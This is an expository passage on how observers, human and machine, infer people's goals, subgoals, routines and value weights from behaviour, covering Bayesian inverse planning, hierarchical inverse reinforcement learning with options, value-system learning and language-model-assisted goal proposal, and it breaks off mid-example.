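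A correlation of 0.973 is probably easier to achieve here than it looks. Most of the 63 possible lists are implausible for any given job, and ruling out lists that no one would choose raises a model's correlation. The comparison with the Independent model is more informative. That model had the same advantage and used the same theory of how workers move. It differed only in not comparing paths with one another, which lowered the correlation to 0.644.

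### Subgoals that cost no detour

Comparing paths can reveal a subgoal even when it requires no detour. In the earlier example of the walk to the library, the pharmacy was on the only shortest route, so the observer couldn't tell whether it was a subgoal. If there are several shortest routes and the walker always chooses the one past the pharmacy, her choices are evidence that it is.

Suppose a worker can reach her destination by three equally short routes, each passing a different item in the first row. If she doesn't need anything from that row, then in the model she chooses at random and passes item 1 with probability 1/3. If she needs item 1, she passes it almost every time, because the other two routes don't go past it. So each trip past item 1 is about three times as likely if she needs it as if she needs nothing from that row.

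Suppose the prior probability that she needs item 1 is 1%. One trip past it raises the probability to only about 3%. But the likelihood ratios from each trip multiply, so after four trips the combined ratio is 3⁴ = 81 and the probability is 45%. After eight trips, the ratio is 3⁸ = 6,561 and the probability is above 98%, even though every trip was as short as possible.

The evidence builds up more slowly if there are two lists. Suppose half of the deliveries need item 1 and half need item 3. The worker then never has to pass item 2, whereas a worker choosing at random would avoid it on all eight trips with probability (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the two lists is only about 26. Nakahashi and colleagues included a job of this kind, with the lists [1] and [3] and no detours on any path. People and the full model identified both lists correctly, but the simpler methods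 failed.

The same reasoning applies to the order in which someone does things. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a robot that must infer a task, including its subgoals and their order, from one to three demonstrations. One task is to put kitchen utensils upright in a pot in order of size. This may take no more effort than any other order, so the rule can't be inferred from efficiency alone. But with three utensils, a person who doesn't care about the order will follow size order by chance one time in six, and in three demonstrations in a row only one time in 216. Zandonati and colleagues therefore score an explanation partly on whether it is specific enough to make the demonstration likely compared with plausible alternatives.

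These calculations assume that someone who doesn't need the item chooses independently on each trip, and with equal probability. A worker who prefers the left-hand aisle will pass item 1 on all eight trips without needing it. Because one preference explains all eight trips, an observer who multiplies by three each time will become very confident, wrongly, that she needs the item. Varying the starting place helps, as it did with the aliens, because her usual aisle will sometimes be the longer route, which gives her a reason to go another way if she doesn't need the item.

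A language-model agent showed such a bias in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent had to cross a grid by one of two equally short paths, one of which had a key on it. The key was useless because there was no door to open, but the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time. An observer who expects an even split when the key isn't needed, and who allows for more than one list as the warehouse model does, would conclude that the agent needed the key on about 35% of its trips and chose at random on the rest. That conclusion fits the data well, even though the agent never needed the key.

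### Helping with the next delivery

Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that uses the lists it has inferred from earlier deliveries. A worker chooses one of three destinations and one of the lists for that destination, and sets off. The helper uses those inferred lists and her path so far to estimate the probability that each item in the third row is on her list. It acts only when the probability for an item passes a threshold. It then tells the worker which item it will fetch, and she plans a new route that skips the item.

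The score is the worker's net reward for the delivery, so a helper that saves her a two-move detour adds 4 points.

The simulation covered three kinds of job. Each destination had either one list with a single item from the third row, one list with an item from the second row and another from the third, or two lists with one third-row item each. For every set of lists, the helper first learned from example paths and then took part in 99 deliveries, nine from each of 11 starting points. Nakahashi and colleagues repeated this five times for each set. They compared the full model with the three simpler methods, with no helper, and with a helper that knew the true lists.

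The full model generally helped more than the simpler methods and almost as much as the helper that knew the lists, even when it had learned from only a few paths. With more than two example paths, its scores were also stable between repetitions, while those of the simpler methods varied a good deal. This is to be expected, because the simpler methods depend so heavily on which paths they learn from. For example, a helper using the Copy model may fetch an item that an earlier worker picked up only because it was on her way.

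This is a favourable test because the simulated workers always took the best route for their list. A real worker who got lost or distracted would give the helper misleading evidence. Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios extremely simplistic compared with real human behaviour. They also note that in their model, efficiency does not affect the choice between lists, although a person with several ways of doing a job would tend to pick an easier one.

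### What the observer knew in advance

The people and the models in these experiments were given a complete map, including the walls. In the warehouse, only nine things could be subgoals, a list could include at most three of them, and reaching a subgoal always meant going to a particular place. The aliens' subgoals could be on any square, but they were also places, with at most one per trip. The models were also given how much each move counted against a plan. So the experiments show that people are good at choosing among subgoals of a kind they already know about, which is easier than coming up with the possibilities themselves.

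People think of subgoals even without a list to choose from. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched robots learn by trial and error and described in their own words what the robots were trying to do. They mentioned subgoals such as finding the exit, locating some medicine and not letting it fly off the table. Some observers thought a robot had no goal at all, an answer that wasn't available in the warehouse study.

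The models also assume that the final goal is the place where the trip ends. This is correct by design in the warehouse, where a worker gets the 100 points only for the delivery, but it may be wrong in everyday life. The man who stops at the market on his way home isn't shopping in order to get home, so the market is a separate goal and not a subgoal in the strict sense. It may even have been the reason he went out. Dividing his path into segments shows where he stopped and in what order, but a subgoal can still be mistaken for a final goal.

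Two papers from 2026 loosen some of these restrictions and keep others. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, object that earlier models treat the agent as a point on a grid. In their model, the agent has a body with hands, and the blocks have weight and can fall. In one experiment, 60 people watched someone building with blocks and judged either which structure the builder had in mind or which action the builder would take on the way to a known structure. The best first action can depend on physics. In one case, the builder can pick up a red block and let the blocks it was supporting drop into their final positions instead of placing them one by one. The model's judgments were close to people's, and it did better than a version without gravity. It treats the finished structure as the goal and generates the intermediate steps by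 planning, so it doesn't discover lists of subgoals from repeated behaviour.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) represents tasks as a hierarchy. Making soup, for example, breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking it. The same task may break down in several ways, and the model assumes that people prefer the simpler ones. It calculates how probable the observed actions are under each high-level task, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each task is. If the cook picks up a plate halfway through, the model can treat this as a stray action and still favour soup, whereas an earlier method that accepted only perfect matches would rule soup out.

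In this approach, chopping the onion is a subgoal of making soup because the hierarchy supplied to the model includes it as part of that task. The model doesn't have to rely on the order of the cook's actions to work this out. However, someone must write down all the tasks and all the ways of carrying them out beforehand. The soup model can recognise a much deeper structure than the warehouse model, but only if that structure has been supplied. The warehouse model could infer a list that no one had given it, as long as the items on the list were already specified in the model.

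## When the planner itself thinks in chunks

In the warehouse and the soup recipe, the subgoals come from the task itself. Anyone filling an order that includes item 5 has to get item 5, and anyone making the soup needs a chopped onion. But people also divide up tasks that don't require it, because a few large choices are easier to make than hundreds of small ones.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider someone who wants to cross a city. She chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have served her well before. She could easily borrow a friend's bicycle, which might be faster, but she doesn't think of it. An observer who assumes that she weighed every way of crossing the city has to explain why she passed over the best one, and may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

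Routes raise the same problem. Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning. When she visits a friend across town, she walks to the station first and carries on from there. Her route is longer than necessary, but she doesn't want anything at the station. The subgoal model would infer that she wants to stop there, and observing more visits would strengthen that inference because she passes the station every time.

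Cundy and Filan point out that the warehouse model assumes the task has a hierarchy, whereas theirs assumes that people impose one as a shortcut. A person's plan may then be the best combination of their routines without being the best plan overall.

### Options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software to earn rewards through trial and error, call a chunk of this kind an option. It is a multi-step skill, such as "go to the station", that a planner chooses as if it were one action. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option by three components:

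- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running;
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

For "go to the station", the initiation set might be every street in the part of town the woman knows. The policy is the series of turns she makes, and the option ends when she reaches the station. Cundy and Filan also count a single action as an option that always ends after one step. A planner can therefore mix routines with individual steps, such as walking to the station without thinking and then choosing each turn from there.

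Klissarov and colleagues compare options to the functions in a programming language, which save a programmer from writing everything in machine code but can make the program slower. Options can reduce hundreds of small decisions to a handful. But an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to behave optimally. In their example, a skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle.

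### Adding up the hidden choices

Cundy and Filan built options into Bayesian IRL and called the result Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL). The person in their model chooses among options in the same way that a Boltzmann-rational person chooses among actions:

P(o | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, o)) / Σₒ′ exp(β Q_θ(s, o′))

Here θ is the reward function, and Q_θ(s, o) is the value of starting option o in state s. In the walk to the library, Q was the value of a step if the walker acted as well as possible afterward. Cundy and Filan instead define Q as the value if her later choices are as noisy as the current one.

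She can choose an option carelessly but, once she has started it, carry it out much more reliably. Either the option fixes her actions completely, or she is Boltzmann-rational within it but with a higher β. A flat model, which has no options, uses a single β for everything, so it predicts that she either takes an efficient route or wanders. It doesn't predict that she will follow an inefficient route precisely, unless she likes something along the way.

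The observer sees the woman's steps but not her options, so he has to consider every sequence of options that could have produced those steps:

P(actions | θ) = Σᵢ P(actions | option sequence i) × P(option sequence i | θ)

The first factor is the probability that carrying out the options she chose would produce exactly the observed steps, which is 1 if the options involve no randomness. The second is the product of the probabilities of her choices. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for θ.

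A small example shows how much this can matter. A woman walks to work along a main road and passes six corners where she could turn onto a side street. All the routes take the same time, except that staying on the main road after the last corner adds a minute's wait at traffic lights. She stays on the main road the whole way. Each minute lowers her utility by 1, and β is 1. The observer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to her liking the main road so much that she would never leave it, and 0.9 to her only wanting to get to work.

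In the flat model, a woman who only wants to get to work has no reason to prefer either direction at the first five corners, because she can still turn off later. She stays on the main road with probability 1/2 at each. At the sixth, staying adds a minute to her walk, so the probability is about 0.27. The whole walk has a probability of about 0.8%, and the observer becomes 93% confident that she likes the main road.

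Now suppose that she also has the option "take the main road all the way". At each corner she can turn off, walk one more block, or start the option. Seven sequences produce the observed walk, because she can start the option at any of the six corners or walk every block as a separate choice. Starting it at the first corner has a probability of about 16%, and the seven sequences add up to about 27%. The observer's confidence that she likes the main road is then only 29%. (For simplicity, these figures use the Q from the library example.)

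The flat model treats the walk as six choices in favour of the main road, but the woman may have made only one.

### The taxi driver

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on a standard problem in which a taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place, and earns 20 for a successful delivery. In their version, the driver can enter up to five of the squares without losing a point, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. The observer is given all the other rewards and has to infer which squares these are.

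The simulated driver has options that lead to squares near the landmarks but not to the landmarks themselves. Cundy and Filan imagine a driver who works one square east of landmark B. This driver finds it easiest to reach B by driving to work and then going one square west, even if this isn't the shortest route.

BIHRL first received the driver's options as input. It continued to assign high probability to the true reward function as the number of observed trips rose to five. Under standard Bayesian IRL, that probability fell toward zero, because each new trip added odd moves that the method could account for only by changing the rewards.

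In a harder test, the observer didn't know the driver's options. BIHRL averaged over every set of up to three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for standard Bayesian IRL.

The test favours BIHRL because the simulated driver plans exactly as BIHRL assumes, both figures are for the β that generated the trips, and the driver's options were among those BIHRL considered. So the result shows how badly a flat model can go wrong when a person plans with options, but not how often people plan that way.

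### Wikispeedia

Cundy and Filan also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia. In this game, a player starts at one Wikipedia article and tries to reach another by clicking as few links as possible. The player's goal is known, so researchers can check whether a model infers it correctly from the first few clicks.

The modelled player loses 1 point for each click and gains 20 for reaching the target. Cundy and Filan fitted the model to half of the games, and each option is to go to one of the pages that appeared most often in that half. The five most common were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. Adding options halved the negative log likelihood, a measure of how badly the model fits the games. The fit was best with about 150 options. Cundy and Filan think this number is reasonable, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate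 to them expertly.

They then tested the model on the other half of the games. Given the first part of a player's path, it had to choose between the true target and a random page equally far from the player's current position. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The flat model was right 62% of the time on average, and the model with options 66%. This is about as good as one method that Robert West and Jure Leskovec had based on the similarity of the pages' text, but worse than their best model, which used hand-designed features.

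An improvement of four percentage points is modest, but the players were real people and nobody had told them to plan with options. The improvement is weaker evidence about how they were thinking. A player who clicks through to "United States" may be following a familiar route or may just have noticed that the page has many links. The model's options are the most visited pages, so they would help predict the player's clicks in either case.

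### Why the sum grows so fast

The number of option sequences that BIHRL has to consider can double with each extra step in a path. A path of n steps has n − 1 points between steps. If the person might have an option for any stretch of the path, one option could have ended and another begun at any of those points. That gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of dividing up the path, which is 512 for a ten-step path and 524,288 for a twenty-step path. Cundy and Filan left out Wikispeedia paths of more than 20 steps because those paths caused computational difficulties.

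The observer can reduce the work by discarding improbable sequences along the way. Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of human behaviour, since the observer might discard the sequence the person actually followed.

The sum is easier to compute than its number of terms suggests. Cundy and Filan's procedure lists every sequence, but in their model a person's next choice depends only on where she is. An observer who knows her options could therefore work along the path and keep a running total, for each point, of the probability that she reached it by any sequence. The work would then grow roughly with the square of the path's length.

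This shortcut doesn't solve the problem of unknown options. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, there are 4²⁵ (about a million billion) ways to assign one move to each square, and a person's routines could be any set of them. The taxi example was manageable because Cundy and Filan allowed only 16 destinations and at most three options, which leaves 697 sets. They say the same search would not scale to the 150 options of the Wikispeedia model.

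An observer who allows any option, like one who allows any subgoal, can explain every path perfectly. With options, he does this by supposing that the person has a routine for exactly that path. Unless his prior favours routines that she could use on many trips, he will invent habits where he would otherwise have invented desires.

### What other methods recover

BIHRL is designed to infer what a person wants while accounting for her routines. Other hierarchical IRL methods also divide behaviour into chunks, but they start with different information and infer different things.

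Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a demonstration into parts and give each its own simple reward function. According to *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016), each function gives a positive reward at one point and zero everywhere else, so that point is in effect a subgoal. The method uses a Dirichlet process to infer the number of subgoals, as the warehouse study later did.

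This approach can handle tasks like walking to a postbox and back home, which Michini and How say earlier algorithms would fail on. A person on this walk passes the same corner in both directions. A single reward function that depends only on location can't explain why she goes one way at that corner and the other way a few minutes later, but two subgoals can.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that working back from decisions may give more insight into the demonstrator's motivation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) more cautiously describes the parts as "presumed" to represent subtasks with their own subgoals. For the woman who visits her friend by way of the station, the method would probably find a subgoal at the station, which would correctly describe her route but not what she wants.

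According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), the method also ignores the order of the steps. It therefore doesn't use the fact that a person heading for the postbox now was probably heading there a second ago.

Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the options and look for the rewards. Their algorithm receives the demonstrator's states and actions together with the option in use at each step, so it has no hidden sequences to add up. It then looks for reward functions that are compatible with the options, which means that small changes to how the demonstrator carries out an option, or to when she stops, would not increase her expected reward. In symbols, if θ now stands for the parameters of the options' policies, ϑ for those of their stopping rules, and ρ for the expected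 reward, the conditions are:

∇_θ ρ = 0 and ∇_ϑ ρ = 0

Many reward functions meet these conditions, including some for which the demonstrator is doing as badly as possible, since the slope is also zero at a minimum. Hwang and colleagues therefore use the second derivatives to select a reward function for which her behaviour appears to be a local maximum.

The result is a separate reward function for each option. Hwang and colleagues argue that Michini and How's approach suits tasks with definite subgoals, while their own method can also handle chunks that don't end at any particular place, such as keeping a car in its lane. They use the recovered rewards mainly to help software learn related tasks faster. But the method has to be given the options in advance, so it can't detect that a person had different routines.

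*SPLASH!* (2025) also uses the options framework, but it learns by comparing demonstrations in pairs. This kind of method looks for a reward function that gives the better demonstration in each pair a higher total reward. The comparisons indicate which parts of the behaviour to improve on and not just copy, which a single imperfect demonstration does not show.

### Skills for imitation

Robotics researchers often want chunks for the more practical reason that a robot can learn a complicated task more easily in pieces. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) teach a robot to grip a box with a special tool. The robot has to position the tool above the box, press against it without pushing in a locking pin too early, and then push the pin while rotating the tool.

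The method groups demonstrated actions into skills based on both whether they lead efficiently to the same subgoal and whether they share features such as the amount of force. Each skill therefore has a target position for the tool and a normal range of force. If a measurement falls outside that range, the robot can recognise that something has gone wrong and try to recover.

Willibald and Lee say they aim to understand the rationale behind demonstrations. For this task, the subgoals approximate the demonstrator's reasons well, since she positions the tool in order to press and presses in order to lock. But the rationale covers only the position of the tool and the forces on it, not why she wants the box.

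Other methods don't look for the reasons behind behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues list several properties that researchers want from automatically discovered options, such as reproducing recorded behaviour accurately, covering a wide range of behaviour, or helping an agent explore. Some methods require only that the options produce behaviour different enough to tell them apart. These requirements are sensible for training a robot, but a set of options can meet all of them without matching anything a person was trying to do.

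Three robots could learn the woman's walk to her friend's house in different ways. One might divide it at the station, another at every traffic light, and the third might store it as one long routine. All three could reproduce the walk perfectly, so their success at imitation wouldn't show which division is right or whether she wanted to be at the station.

The differences appear when something changes, such as the road to the station closing. A robot that has learned the station as a goal will look for another way to get there, while the woman will probably go straight to her friend's house. An assistant meant to help her has to account for this difference, but a robot that only repeats the walk on ordinary days can ignore it.

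### Weights on values

Some recent work adds a level above the reward function. A driver may care about her travel time, her comfort and how much fuel she uses, and the balance she strikes between them could explain her choices on many different trips. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover that balance from behaviour. They give each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, its own reward function. A person's value system is then a set of weights, none of them negative:

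R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

In their example, a driver chooses between a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. She gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability. The city route's total is 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6, and the motorway's is 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, although the city route is faster and efficiency matters more to her. An observer who saw only this choice could easily misjudge her priorities.

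The method has two stages. The first learns what each value means in practice from experts, who compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one is than the other on that value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons because behaviour reveals only a person's first choice. If someone always chooses a over b and c, an observer can't tell which of b and c she prefers. The second stage uses IRL to find weights that would lead a planner to visit the same situations and take the same actions as often as the person does.

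Tests of the method used simulated agents. In one test, a firefighter balances professionalism, such as waiting for the right equipment, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the risk. The method recovered the weight given to each to within about 0.002. In more than 99% of cases, it also correctly predicted which of two action sequences the firefighter would prefer.

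The second test used a road network based on part of Shanghai, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights were sometimes quite different from the true ones, but led to practically the same routes. The table gives four examples, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
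| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so drivers who want to save time often choose the same roads as drivers who want to save fuel. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight and another weighted all three values equally, yet their average scores differed by at most 0.002 on each value. An observer could predict either driver's routes very well without knowing whether she cared about sustainability.

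The tests were also easier than real life because the second stage had direct access to each simulated agent's policy and didn't have to estimate it from a limited number of trips. The researchers chose the list of values, and the method assumes that everyone understands those values in much the same way.

It also assumes that values determine every choice except ties, which brings back the problem of the familiar route. Someone who takes the motorway out of habit would appear to give extra weight to whatever advantages it has. If the motorway happened to be better for the environment, her habit could look like environmental concern.

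Two papers extend this approach from individuals to groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) argues that a single value system can misrepresent a society whose members have different priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to sequences of decisions, again in artificial environments.

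Like a single reward function, the weights don't show which things a driver does as a means to other things. A full account of her behaviour would also need her means-end hierarchy and the routines she uses to get around.

### Demonstrations as subgoals

Chunks can also help software follow a demonstration. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) studied an agent, based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, that edits presentations in Google Slides. A recording of a person doing such a task is normally a long list of clicks and keystrokes. The study compared this flat list with a version that grouped the same actions under named subgoals, such as "Open text box tool".

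Forty-three tasks had vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 had precise ones. The agent attempted each task three times in each format and passed if it succeeded at least twice. On the vague tasks, it passed 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a demonstration as a flat list and 90.7% with the grouped version. On the precise tasks, demonstrations made no significant difference, probably because the descriptions already contained what the agent needed to know.

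One task was to add contact information to a slide that had no space for body text. The agent had to open the text box tool with a sequence of four keyboard inputs. The flat list presented these as four unrelated steps, while the grouped version put them under one heading. Adding further details, such as what should be true before and after each subgoal, didn't improve the results.

The evidence that grouping itself helps is weaker than it appears from these percentages. The improvement with the grouped version over no demonstration was statistically significant, but the grouped and flat versions differed by only two tasks out of 43. Xing and colleagues also tested only one model and one application.

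Even a larger difference would not show that the agent had understood the user's purpose, because the automatic checks for the vague tasks accepted any reasonable change. When the task was to make a title and subtitle consistent, for example, the agent passed if they had the same font size and weight, whatever the user had in mind. The subgoals came from a program that divided the recording at points such as a move to a new part of the screen or a switch from navigating to typing. The program's heading for the four keyboard inputs is accurate, but it doesn't include the user's reason for wanting a text box.

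## Where the candidate goals come from

To work out why someone wants a text box, an observer needs some candidate reasons to compare, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply them. It only ranks the goals already on the observer's list. If a goal g has a prior probability of zero, then

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) × 0 / P(actions) = 0

whatever the person does.

Leaving out the right goal also makes the observer too confident about a wrong one. Suppose the woman walking to the library takes her detour to look at the house where she grew up, which is opposite the pharmacy. An observer who considers only "library" and "pharmacy, then library" is still 86% confident that she is going to the pharmacy, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and the pharmacy is the only errand on his list. If he had divided the errand's prior of 0.1 equally between the pharmacy and the house, each would have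 ended with a probability of 0.43.

Researchers still use fixed lists of candidate goals. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer where simulated pedestrians are going, what they prefer and which places they believe are open. The possible destinations are 24 places in six categories, and the network can't learn any others. If a pedestrian were heading for a 25th place, the network would still divide all its probability among the 24.

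### Why the observer can't list everything

It can be hard for an observer to list every goal a person might have, because many goals combine several subgoals and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The warehouse study allowed only 63 delivery lists. If a worker could deliver any combination of the nine items, there would be 511 lists, and with 20 items, more than a million.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this problem with a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks and an observer tries to guess the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words. If the observer simulates a planner with a search budget of B for each of G possible goals at each of T steps, the computation is proportional to G × B × T. Each extra goal therefore adds a fixed amount of computation, but G can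 grow exponentially with the number of parts a goal may have. On a laptop, considering every possible word took about seven seconds per action.

### Guessing from completed subgoals

People seem to think of possible goals by association rather than by going through a list. When a friend boils the kettle, tea comes to mind because boiling water and making tea usually go together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that observers know which subgoals tend to occur together, so seeing one completed quickly brings a whole goal to mind.

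In Block Words, the completed subgoals are parts of words. If n is on top of g, for example, the word might be "song". The model fills in the rest of the word using the statistics of letter sequences in English words. If the latest tower doesn't look like part of a word, the person may have moved the block to reach another that was underneath it, so the model generates words that use the block underneath.

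However, completing words isn't enough. Suppose a person puts i on top of n and k, so the tower reads "ink" from top to bottom. The observer thinks of "pink", which fits so far because only p is missing. The person then puts t on top of p. Someone spelling "pink" would have to take t off before using p. If picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions, that wastes four actions, two to put t there and two to remove it. With β at 1, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, the likelihood of "pink" falls by a factor of about e⁴, or 55, ignoring the normalising constants. An observer who only completed words would keep suggesting "pink", because the tower still reads "ink".

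Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine guessing and planning in an open-ended version of SIPS, the particle method that previously drew its goals from a fixed list. After each action, the new version proposes N new goals based on the person's progress. For each goal, it simulates how someone pursuing it would have planned from the start, and weights the goal by how well those plans explain all the actions so far. It then reweights its earlier guesses and drops weak ones as before, leaving at most N particles.

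"Pink" enters the collection when the tower reads "ink". It loses most of its weight when the person puts t on p, and probably disappears when the algorithm next drops weak guesses.

The weight of a new goal also takes into account how easily the goal comes to mind:

weight of g = P(g, plans, actions) / Q(g)

Here Q(g) is the probability of proposing g. Suppose "pink" and "oink" were equally plausible and explained the actions equally well, but the letter statistics made "pink" four times as likely to be proposed. Each "pink" particle would then get a quarter of the weight of an "oink" particle, so on average "pink" would gain nothing from being proposed more often. But the algorithm can make this correction only for words it has proposed.

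### What people guessed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on 16 Block Words scenarios. They recruited 100 people in the United States, who each watched eight scenarios, so 50 people saw each one. Whenever the animation paused, participants could enter any words of three to eight letters that they thought likely and remove earlier guesses. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses listed.

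The analysis left out 36 of the 800 responses because people never changed their guesses, and 139 because they added guesses but never removed any.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared a model's guesses with people's by dividing the probability the two sets shared by the total they covered between them. If two observers each split their probability equally between two words and agree on only one word, they score 0.33. The researchers did not use ordinary correlation because two sets of guesses can correlate well just by giving zero to the same words.

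The table compares the combined model with exact inference over every possible word and with word completion alone.

| Method | Words considered | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 145 to 807 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Completion and planning | 2 to 50 particles | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.95 |
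| Completion alone | 2 to 50 particles | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.003 or less |

The combined model matched people's guesses only slightly better than the other models did, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had chosen its settings to fit those guesses. People's guesses overlapped with one another's at 0.44, so the model also missed much of what they had in common. It matched people most closely when it used only two particles, which suggests that people consider few words at a time.

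The combined model also gave the true word slightly more probability than exact inference did, although exact inference covered every word. This is probably because completion concentrates on words the towers already suggest, while exact inference spreads probability over hundreds of words.

Individual scenarios provide clearer evidence that people both guess and check. In one, the likely words included "make", "fake" and "take" until the person spelling the word put m on top of f. Someone spelling "make" would have put m somewhere better, and someone spelling "fake" would now have to uncover f. People switched to "take", as did both models that used planning, but the model that used only completion did not. In scenarios designed to make some obvious completions irrational, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the completion-only model.

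Other scenarios were "garden paths", in which the first few actions suggested a plausible word but turned out to be only a way to reach other blocks. In one, people kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after later actions had made them less likely. Exact inference avoids this mistake because it keeps every possible word under consideration from the start. The combined model made the same mistake when it had only two particles, since it could easily have dropped the right word or never generated it. Completion alone failed differently, because it didn't keep its earlier guesses and based new ones on the person's latest action. People held on to their first ideas even more than the combined model did, perhaps because they don't look for new ideas after every action.

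In a garden-path case, the observer mistakes an intermediate step for part of the goal. For example, he sees the person build a tower and assumes it is part of the finished word, when the person only wanted those blocks out of the way.

Uncommon words caused a different problem. In one scenario the word was "chump", and the blocks moved in an order that made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step. The combined model with two particles usually missed it too, but exact inference gave it a substantial probability one judgment point earlier, despite its low prior.

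A low prior is therefore different from a low chance of coming to mind. If a goal has a prior of 1% and makes the observed actions a thousand times more likely than the alternatives do, its posterior is about 91%. Suppose instead that an observer has a 1% chance of thinking of the goal on each guess. If he makes two guesses after each of five actions, the chance that he ever considers it is only about 10%, however well it explains the actions. With 50 guesses after each action, the chance rises to about 92%.

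### Language models as a source of goals

Letter statistics can suggest candidate words, but they can't suggest why someone might walk past a pharmacy. For other settings, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using language models to learn which subgoals go together, since these models are trained on enormous amounts of text. A language model can also estimate how well a goal explains someone's actions, so the observer doesn't have to run a planner.

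Zandonati and colleagues use a language model that can process images to propose goals, and a planner to score them. Their method, Rational Inverse Reasoning, is the one that had to infer that someone was putting utensils in a pot in order of size. The language model writes short Python programs that turn a description of any scene into goals, subgoals and constraints. A program can refer to "the largest triangle" instead of a particular block, so it can apply to objects the robot has never seen.

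The planner checks whether the demonstration achieves what the program requires, and whether there was a better way to achieve it. The language model then uses the scores, along with details such as which subgoal failed, to revise its programs.

Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 simulated tasks, such as putting the largest triangle in the top right corner and the other triangles in the bottom left. They compared the full method with a version in which the language model had to improve its programs without the planner's scores. On the 25 tasks that mainly involved where objects went and in what order, the full method succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for the version without scores. On the other ten tasks, which also involved conditions or counting, the success rates were 24% and 14%.

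Part of the benefit came from better proposals. On the harder tasks, allowing the version without the planner to propose more programs made little difference, because the language model rarely produced a plausible one. The planner's feedback led the model to try different kinds of programs.

The method also learned four long sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm, with mixed success. It found the right program for three of them after one demonstration, but didn't find the fourth even after three. In new scenes, its plans met the demonstrator's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, its plans met the aim 10% of the time after three demonstrations, and none of the programs was right. Even with the right program, the planner sometimes failed in a cluttered scene, and the arm sometimes dropped things.

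Four tasks are too few to estimate how often the method would find the right program in general. The programs are also limited, because each must end in an instruction the planner can carry out, such as placing one object in or on another, or keeping an object upright. A program can express "sort the blocks by colour", but the planner cannot represent "clear a space so the children can do their homework".

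AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the language model for more of the steps. This is the system that did badly with small language models in the study of scripts. The language model proposes a few hypotheses about what a person wants, believes or has seen, discards the least likely, and estimates the probabilities for Bayes' rule. If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state to its model of the person or considers earlier events, balancing the gain in certainty against the added complexity.

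In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowing. She starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM estimates the probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model leaves out her actions and gives 0.50. AutoToM then adds her goal and what she does with the roses, which is evidence about her belief.

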